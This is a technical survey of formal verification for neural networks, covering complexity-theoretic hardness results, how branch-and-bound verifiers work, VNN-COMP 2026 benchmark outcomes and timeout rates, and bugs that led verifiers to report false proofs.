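Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) tools come from automated logic. One of them, Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, starts from a linear program that leaves out the ReLU rule. It then repairs neurons whose values break the rule, and splits a neuron only if its values keep breaking the rule. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) contrasts this with ReluVal, which splits the input set along the dimensions that affect the output most.

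Tools such as αβ-CROWN mostly avoid linear programs. They bound each case by CROWN-style propagation, using the signs already fixed as added constraints, and process many cases at once on a graphics processor. The bounds for one case may be looser than a linear program's, but the tool processes many more cases per second. With any of these designs, the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

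### NP-complete to violate, coNP-complete to prove

Complexity theory studies how the running time of the best possible method grows with the size of the problem. A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Very few researchers expect this result, which is written P = NP.

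Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether any allowed input breaks the requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They were right, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired it. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that a counterexample with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, the network is linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether any allowed input produces that pattern and breaks the requirement.

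Their other repair concerned the hardness half of the proof, which has to force real-valued inputs to behave like true and false. The original device was meant to accept only inputs very near 0 or 1, but it accepted every input in between as well. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, however long it took to find, but no known certificate that there are no violations is always short. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) makes a verifier write out its search tree, with an arithmetic contradiction at the end of every branch. Another program can check each contradiction, but the tree can have exponentially many branches.

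Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They showed the same for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Their one-layer result is about whether the output can equal an exact value when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that checking any fixed upper limit on the output is also hard, for every input set that contains a ball, however small.

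The construction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The network adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges, where w is the edge's weight, and computes each absolute value with two ReLUs. If the inputs are 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. Deciding whether any grouping makes that total positive is NP-complete. Scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales the output by the same number and preserves its sign, so deciding whether the output can be positive is just as hard within a tiny ball around the origin. Shifting the biases moves the construction to any other centre.

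A smaller radius often speeds up verification in practice because it leaves fewer neurons unstable. But in these networks every neuron switches at the centre of the ball, so shrinking the ball stabilises none of them.

Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

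### Turning a logical formula into a network

The standard way to prove such results is to show that a fast verifier would also solve a logic puzzle that is already known to be hard. The puzzle, called satisfiability, gives a list of clauses such as "a or not b" and asks whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. It is NP-complete when clauses have three parts. Two parts are enough to show the construction, although that version of the puzzle is easy. Here are four clauses:

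- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Whatever a and b are, exactly one clause is false. The formula is unsatisfiable.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a ReLU network M that counts satisfied clauses. It has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For inputs between 0 and 1, it works in three steps:

1. "a" gets the value 2·ReLU(xₐ − ½), and "not a" gets 2·ReLU(½ − xₐ). At most one of them is above 0.
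2. Each clause adds up the values s of its parts and caps the sum at 1, using ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).
3. The output M is the sum over all clauses.

If every input is 0 or 1, M is exactly the number of true clauses. A verifier must also consider inputs such as 0.75, which are neither true nor false. Wurm proves that these inputs never raise M above the maximum reached with 0s and 1s, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that satisfies at least M clauses. For example, M is 2 when both inputs are 0.75, and rounding both to 1 satisfies three clauses. Setting every input to ½ makes M equal to 0, because both "a" and "not a" then get the value 0.

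The specification M ≤ 3.5 holds because no assignment satisfies all four clauses. If we remove the last clause and lower the limit to 2.5, the specification fails. The counterexample is a = b = 1, which also satisfies the three remaining clauses. In general, a formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when M ≤ m − ½ fails. Wurm's network for n variables and m clauses has only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons besides the inputs, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every formula quickly.

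Branch and bound does on this network what a person would do with the formula. Suppose it bounds each clause separately. Each can contribute at most 1, so the first bound is 4, which is above 3.5. Splitting at xₐ = ½ amounts to trying a as true and then as false, but the bound stays at 4 in both halves, because every clause can still reach 1 through b. Only after splitting on b as well do the bounds drop:

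| xₐ | x_b | Clause whose value is 0 | Upper bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least ½ | at least ½ | not a or not b | 3 |
| at least ½ | at most ½ | not a or b | 3 |
| at most ½ | at least ½ | a or not b | 3 |
| at most ½ | at most ½ | a or b | 3 |

With two variables, the search had to check all four cases. Better bounds and a better splitting order reduce the number of cases for many formulas, but a method that needed only polynomially many cases for every formula, and polynomial time for each case, would prove P = NP.

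### Rounded arithmetic and smooth activations

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification against linear specifications is still NP-complete when a network computes with numbers of limited width. The problem becomes harder when the specification refers to individual bits of the inputs and outputs and the bit width is also part of the query, written as an ordinary number. The width can then be exponentially larger than the number of digits used to write it, and so can the length of a counterexample.

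Under those conditions verification is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe these problems are harder than any problem in NP. Alsmann and colleagues proved this completeness result for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant width. For general floating point, they showed only that the difficulty lies between PSPACE and a much larger class. The increase from NP to PSPACE comes from the richer specification language, although an earlier paper had led some readers to attribute it to rounding itself.

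For the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two smooth activation functions built from the exponential function, no one knows whether a complete verifier can exist. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open. ReLU splitting has no counterpart here, because fixing the sign of a sigmoid's input does not make the function linear.

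The obstacle is the demand for an exact answer, because the problem is back in NP if the verifier may be wrong by a small tolerance. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) define one such version in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may answer either way in between. They prove this version NP-complete for all the common smooth activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons. A specification with a built-in safety margin can often tolerate this error, so the open question about exact verification matters less to engineers than to logicians.

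### Networks in a loop, hidden triggers and faulty weights

A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects its next input. Bournez and colleagues studied the simplest case, a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer, whose output becomes its next input. They proved that such loops can simulate any computer program. Two of the four numbers store the program's memory as strings of the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, the third is scratch space, and the fourth is a flag that turns positive and stays positive if the program reads a digit that is not part of a valid encoding. The flag extends the result to ordinary boxes of inputs, where most points are invalid encodings.

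The difficulty of deciding whether the loop ever reaches a given set depends on how the query limits the number of steps. If the query grows with the number of steps, as when a developer writes out one copy of the network per step, the problem is NP-complete. If the query gives the number in digits, so that one million takes only seven, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, and no polynomial-time method exists whether or not P = NP. If there is no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers correctly for every such network.

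The undecidability depends on storing unlimited memory in one number, which no physical machine can do. A verifier can also still handle many loops. If a single query proves that every state in a safe set leads to a state in the same set, a system that starts in the set stays there forever. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this kind of check for controllers of linear systems.

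Wurm also classifies several security questions. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch of specific pixels, that makes it output one particular class. To detect a backdoor, a verifier must determine whether some patch works on all images. When each patch pixel has finitely many possible values, this problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that theorists expect to be distinct. If they are distinct, no scanner that makes a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier can decide every case.

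Bit flips in memory and the imprecision of analogue chips make the weights in use differ slightly from those in the file. When weights are uncertain, each one multiplies an uncertain value from the layer before, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. Even for networks with no activation function, where ordinary verification is a single linear program, Wurm proves that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Tightening the tolerance does not make it easier. The proof requires some weights to be used on two connections, as happens in convolutional layers, and the question is open for networks where every connection has its own weight. A proof from today's complete verifiers normally covers only the exact weights in the file.

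Some less familiar properties are no harder to verify than robustness. For example, a lender may need to prove that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that this problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so existing verifiers can check the property once someone translates the specification.

### Cases with polynomial-time methods

Sälzer and Lange's certificate also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on-off lists to try. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the number of lists is bounded too, and verification takes time polynomial in everything else. The same is true if only the number of unstable neurons is bounded, because a stable ReLU is already linear on the input set.

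Verification can also be faster when a network has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary that cuts the input space in two. Ferlez and Shoukry list the regions between these boundaries and solve linear programs in each. With 50 neurons and five inputs, there are at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of signs. For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows no faster than the d-th power of the number of neurons, so the method takes polynomial time. With 50 neurons and 50 or more inputs, the limit is 2^50 regions, which is the same as the number of sign combinations.

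The dependence on d is probably unavoidable. A 2025 result by Froese, Grillo and colleagues implies, under a standard assumption, that every exact method for these networks needs time that grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent that rises with the number of inputs. Deep networks can be hard to verify even with few inputs. Bournez and colleagues proved verification NP-complete for ordinary feedforward networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow.

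For a fixed number of inputs, Ferlez and Shoukry also give a polynomial-time method for verifying two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of linear functions. These networks can represent any function a ReLU network can, but the conversion may need exponentially more neurons, so a developer who converts a deep network just to use the faster method may gain nothing. The method is more useful for networks trained in lattice form from the start.

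### Random noise on the weights

Networks built from logical formulas have weights of exactly ½ or 1, for example. Training almost never produces such exact values, so the hard cases may disappear when the weights are changed slightly at random. This happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on certain contrived problems. In 2004, Spielman and Teng used an approach called smoothed analysis to show that the method is fast on average after small random changes to any problem.

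Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to verification. An adversary picks a network, random noise changes each weight and bias independently, and the verifier must give an exact answer for the noisy network. Soltanalian proved that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial running time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, so if it contained NP, satisfiability would have a fast randomised solver. The theorem holds for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048.

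The proof needs networks whose answer survives the noise:

1. Start from a version of satisfiability that is still NP-hard, in which either all m clauses can be true together or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false.
2. Build a network whose maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. The maximum is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others.
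3. Put the threshold halfway, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.
4. Add the noise. It shifts the output by less than m/110 on average, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

The margin has to grow with the network. In numerical tests, Soltanalian compared these networks with others in which only one small block decided the answer. As the number of blocks grew from 1 to 128, the noise that the guarantee could tolerate hardly changed for the first type but shrank by a factor of more than 100 for the second. So noise eliminates some hard cases, but not enough to make verification easy in general.

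Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks. In the theorem, an adversary still chooses the starting network. Training may produce wide margins or few unstable neurons, and the theorem does not rule out that these properties could make verification fast.

### One network and one time limit

NP-hardness describes how running time grows across an endless family of networks, and it sets no minimum time for any particular query. In the 2026 competition, tools settled every ACAS Xu query even though the general problem is NP-complete. Exponential growth may be manageable when the exponent is small, as with ten unstable neurons, which give at most 1,024 cases. Even polynomial growth may make verification impractical, since doubling the neurons in a one-layer network with five inputs multiplies Ferlez and Shoukry's limit on the running time by at least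 128.

A timeout is therefore not evidence that a query is intrinsically hard. The verifier may have split the wrong neuron early on, and another complete tool might finish in seconds. No theorem here covers trained networks as a class, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they are easy to verify, and only measurements can show how often verifiers succeed on them.

Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a verifier that avoids timeouts on all networks, so a deployment rule will always need a provision for them. For exact questions about sigmoid networks or endless loops, even unlimited time may not guarantee an answer.

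Extra time also helps less than it seems to. In a search where most branches still need splitting, doubling the time limit allows about one more split along every branch, and multiplying it by 3,600 allows fewer than twelve. If a query is still far from finished at its time limit, the developer will usually do better to tighten the bounds, change the splitting order or retrain the network to have fewer unstable neurons.

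## How often current verifiers give no answer

In the 2026 competition, the best verifier settled 94% of the queries in the main track, either proving the property or finding a violation. On individual benchmarks, it settled between 61.5% and 100%. These figures depend heavily on which queries the organisers included and how long they let the tools run. They are good evidence about which networks are hard to verify, but a poor estimate of how often a developer will get "unknown" on a new network.

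### How the competition works

A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related queries, usually from one application. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, and the teams that enter tools vote on them. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular benchmarks for 2026, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. Many of the networks classify images, but others control aircraft, predict power flows in a grid, look up database records or detect malware.

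Each benchmark's proposer sets its time limits, which are supposed to total no more than six hours. The average limit in the regular track is 141 seconds per query. Limits range from 20 seconds for some small sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for VGG16, a large image classifier. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams in 2026 chose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of memory and one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own memory.

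Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools for each one. NNV's team, for example, chooses the starting method for each benchmark according to the size of the network and its input. An engineer who runs the same tool on an unfamiliar network doesn't have this advantage.

### What the tools settled

Thirteen tools took part. The table shows the four that settled the most queries in the regular track, along with SuperSimple, a simple baseline that combines an attack with bounds.

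| Tool | Proved | Violated | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as αβ-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most violations in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find with a standard attack, and the sophisticated methods do better mainly on properties that hold. For a developer who needs proofs, the choice of verifier matters much more than it would appear from the totals.

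Vibecheck, new in 2026, came within 56 queries of a tool that rests on years of published research. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If AI agents can write a competitive verifier this quickly, inconclusive results caused by missing features, such as an unsupported layer type, should become easier to fix. Harder obstacles remain, since the two leading tools struggled on largely the same benchmarks.

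The 2026 totals cannot be compared directly with those of 2025, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks and VGG16 was in the extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Even on a benchmark that appears in both years, a higher score may not be due to a better algorithm. For example, PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card in 2025 and on one with a graphics card in 2026. The organisers also tightened the checks on counterexamples in 2026. They now want to add benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

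### Results by benchmark

αβ-CROWN left 208 queries open in the regular track and answered one wrongly. These are its results on ten of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Violated | No answer | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100% |
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
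| YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 91.7% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80.0% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80.0% |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% |

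αβ-CROWN left open only three of the 1,132 queries in the other 14 benchmarks. Five image-classification benchmarks (the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, CORA, TinyImageNet and certified training) account for 190 of the 208 open queries.

Two benchmarks can have the same share of settled queries but very different results. αβ-CROWN settled 80% of the queries for both CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, but most of the CIFAR-100 answers were proofs, while all the traffic-sign answers were counterexamples. The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning many of their weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. No tool proved any of their 45 robustness properties. Since at least 36 of these properties are false, better verifiers could add at most nine proofs, and the developer's main problem is that the networks lack robustness.

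The YOLO result covers a much weaker requirement than correct object detection. The benchmark replaces most of the original detector with a far smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A proof shows that, for every allowed change to the image, at least one bounding box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. The network could meet this requirement and still report objects that are not there.

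ACT's result on the vision transformers needs independent confirmation. The tool, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than any other tool, but settled less than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 queries. The vision transformer benchmark is unlikely to expose a wrong proof because its designers removed the images on which an attack succeeded.

### Why parameter counts predict little

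αβ-CROWN proved every VGG16 property but gave no answer on more than a third of the vision transformer queries, even though VGG16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as each of the transformers. Extra parameters make each bound computation slower and use more memory, but they add cases to the search only if they create unstable neurons.

ReluSplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites networks so that some of their stable neurons become unstable. The outputs stay the same, so each property is true or false as before, but verification becomes harder. αβ-CROWN still settled all 120 queries, some of which use the original networks for comparison. Bright settled 68% of them and SuperSimple 43%.

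Input splitting can make even a large network easy to verify if it has few inputs. Five tools settled all 32 queries for two-level lattice networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and αβ-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries.

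VGG16 takes 150,528 numbers as input, so a large input does not by itself make verification hard. Difficulty depends more on how much of the input the specification allows to change, and by how much. Some VGG16 specifications allow a single pixel to change, while others allow all of them to change. The MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, has networks with 5,376 inputs, and αβ-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries. The guarantees are very narrow, however, because the specifications allow only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

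The operations inside a network also affect how often a verifier gives no answer. The vision transformers are small, but their attention layers multiply computed values together and pass the results through a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. A verifier has to relax these operations as well as the ReLUs.

### 60,000 queries on networks trained for verification

The largest set of timeout figures comes from the work behind the certified-training benchmark. Certified training penalises loose bounds, which makes a network easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out.

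The last column of the table shows the number of timeouts divided by the number of correctly classified images. A misclassified image is already a counterexample when unchanged, so practically all timeouts should involve correctly classified images.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Timeouts among correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 7.9% |
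| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.6% |

Across all six networks, verification times out on about 8% of correctly classified images. The rate for all images is lower, at 4.99%, partly because the networks misclassify many images, which are easy to settle.

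The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius have fewer timeouts than those trained for the smaller one. A larger radius usually makes a given network harder to verify, but these are different networks, and training for a radius of 8/255 probably favors tight bounds more strongly. The networks trained for 8/255 are also much less accurate. The radius therefore predicts the timeout rate poorly unless one also knows how the developer trained the network.

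Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At radius 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one, 66.04% against 60.28%. But if the property held for every query that timed out, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of the images and the standard one on 72.62%. The 2,994 queries that timed out took almost 35 days of computing time.

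### How the choice of queries changes the rate

Kaulen picked the 60 queries of the certified-training benchmark from this larger run. For each network, he took two queries that αβ-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. So αβ-CROWN had already timed out on 30% of the benchmark queries, compared with 5% of the full set. The competition also had a shorter average time limit of six minutes. αβ-CROWN left 22 of the 60 queries (36.7%) unsolved, more than seven times its timeout rate on the full set from the same six networks.

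Other benchmarks leave out easy queries without keeping to fixed proportions. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every image on which plain CROWN could prove robustness, and kept enough images with known counterexamples to make up about 18% of the benchmark. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. This explains why SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and its optimised form, settled only 16.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, all of them violations. On an unfiltered sample, it would have proved some of the removed properties. For the vision transformers, the designers removed images that CROWN could verify and images on which an attack had succeeded, so a quick proof or counterexample was unlikely.

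αβ-CROWN settled 93.8% of queries overall, but this share depends on the mix of benchmarks. Queries on the safeNLP sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the regular track, and αβ-CROWN settled all of them. Without them, its share falls to 90.9%, and SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%. The competition's scoring avoids this problem by giving every benchmark equal weight.

The rates also depend on time limits. The CORA benchmark has a short limit, about 30 seconds per query, to encourage fast verification. αβ-CROWN might settle some of its 28 open queries there if it had a few minutes for each.

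A developer who needs to know how often a verifier will give no answer on a particular network has to measure this on a random sample of the queries that the deployment decision will depend on. The developer should report the time limit, the hardware and the number of queries excluded beforehand. The report should also list proofs and violations separately, because the answers may all be violations even when the verifier settles a high share of queries.

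### Default settings and an hour per query

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tests eight verifiers from around 2022 with their default settings, as an ordinary user would run them. The tests cover 79 networks from earlier research that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 images per network, a perturbation radius of 0.012 and a limit of one hour per query. The shares of queries solved are out of date, but the experiment shows unusually clearly why verifiers fail.

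The number of queries answered depended heavily on the tool. For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, αβ-CROWN settled 1,828 of 2,500 queries and BaDNB settled 2,332. On MNIST, αβ-CROWN settled more, with 2,247 to BaDNB's 1,188. Trying a second tool after an inconclusive result was often worthwhile. At least one of the three GPU-based tools settled 2,364 of the CIFAR-10 queries, 536 more than αβ-CROWN did.

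Many of the failures were tool errors unrelated to loose bounds or a large search. On CIFAR-10, each of the five tools that ran on CPUs failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries because of errors other than timeouts or running out of memory. Most of these errors came from unsupported network structures or had no clear explanation. König ran the tools through a common interface and notes that their standalone versions might have avoided some of the errors.

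More memory helped the verifier nnenum only a little. With three gigabytes, it ran out of memory on 746 of the 2,500 MNIST queries. With thirty gigabytes, it never ran out, but 667 queries timed out instead.

### How much more time helps

The share of queries that a verifier settles tends to rise quickly in the first seconds and then level off. In the 2026 competition, αβ-CROWN settled many of the ACAS Xu queries in about two of the allowed 116 seconds. The pattern is similar in König's MNIST results for the older version of αβ-CROWN. The average running time there was 96 seconds, but about 95 of those seconds came from 61 unsettled queries, each counted as a full hour. The queries that the tool did settle therefore took no more than a few seconds on average.

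To compare tools at equal cost, König also cut the time limit for tools that used graphics cards from an hour to about 77 seconds. BaDNB then settled 1,171 MNIST queries, 1.4% fewer than the 1,188 it settled with the full hour. Many of its remaining failures were on networks it could not process, so a longer limit would not have helped with those.

Since most successful runs finish early, a verifier can save a lot of computing time by stopping runs that are going to time out. König explains that researchers do not know what makes some queries harder than others, so they cannot tell beforehand which ones a verifier will solve. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos instead estimate during the run whether the search will finish in the remaining time, and stop it if a timeout seems likely. This reduced total running time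 by 64% on average, while the verifier certified a comparable number of queries.

Predicting a timeout is easier than predicting the exact running time, and it is enough for allocating computing resources. However, a predicted timeout only suggests that the search will not finish in time and is not evidence about whether the property holds. A developer who uses early stopping should record the stopped queries as inconclusive and note that the verifier did not use its full time limit. Otherwise a later reader may assume that it ran for the full limit.

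### Transformers and language models

The transformers in the 2026 competition are very small by current standards. One has two layers, the other has three, and each has three attention heads, which determine how strongly different parts of the image influence one another. The designers kept the models small because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation layers with a simpler kind. The two models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 123 of the 200 images in the benchmark, αβ-CROWN proved that the label stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than 1/255.

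Larger models need more memory than one graphics card provides, and dividing the work between cards is harder for verification than for training. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two standard training techniques to αβ-CROWN and tests them on two cards.

One technique splits both the weights and the matrices that CROWN computes from them across cards. On a network with a single very wide hidden layer, this halved peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, the implementation uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, because exact CROWN bounds would require the cards to exchange data at every step. The resulting bounds are sound but much looser. On a six-layer MNIST network, they differed from the single-card bounds by up to 792, so they are practically useless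 for a proof.

The other technique splits only the storage of the weights between cards and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds are exactly the same as on a single card, and peak memory for wide networks fell by 34% to 39%. But this saving disappears once the verifier optimises its bounds and starts to split cases, because it then stores a separate slope for each neuron, in each case, for each output bound. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights take up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights between more cards therefore saves little memory in complete verification, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes.

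Their experiments produced one proof for a large convolutional network, which has about 95 megabytes of weights. The proof established a property from the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark. The optimised bounds were tight enough without any splitting, and the same query also succeeded on a single card. They also ran the method on one of the competition's vision transformers, which has about 75,000 parameters, and confirmed that the bounds matched those from one card. They report no proof for that model, and they did not test a language model.

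The safeNLP benchmark was the closest the 2026 competition came to language. It tests two small classifiers, each with 128 hidden neurons. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other has to recognise medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 before passing them to the classifier. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing, and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier has to determine whether the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in that box.

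αβ-CROWN proved this property for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A proof covers the small classifier, but not the language model that produces its input. If a user phrases the question in a way that lands outside the box, the proof does not apply. A violation may also be less serious than it sounds, because the counterexample is a point in the box and there may be no sentence that corresponds to it.

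Some researchers are working on verification for models that generate text. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper in which the developers of NeuralSAT aim to create a relaxation for large GPT models. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe includes a text-generating model, so the share of competition instances that verifiers settled can't be used to estimate how often they would succeed on one.

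## When a verifier's definite answer is wrong

A rule about "unknown" also has to specify how far to trust "proved". If "unknown" blocks deployment, developers will prefer tools that rarely return it, including tools that sometimes wrongly return "proved" instead. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every vision transformer query. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver. No tool in that competition found a counterexample to any of the properties, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

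### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

Verifiers are large programs, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer put at more than 20,000 lines of code in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They point out that "sat" comes with a counterexample, while "unsat" comes with no evidence. A user therefore can't tell a wrong "unsat" from a correct one by looking at the output.

To catch false proofs, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen in advance and to classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier is wrong if it reports a proof for a query that has one of these counterexamples. Each network also comes with ten ordinary queries, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

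The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in vision transformers, and for 10 of the 18 in networks that use the hyperbolic tangent. When splitting on neurons, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for 10 of the 20 in networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a distance other than its own width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. None of the tested tools reported a false proof on the plain ReLU networks, which suggests bugs are more likely in code for less common layers.

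The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries on two networks. These networks contain only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and reshaping operations, so this version could not have exposed the pooling bug or an error in how a verifier handles attention layers.

### Real-number proofs and rounded networks

Most verifiers prove a property of an ideal network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Adding from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The reordered sum 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, so its value can depend on the number format and the order of addition.

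Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

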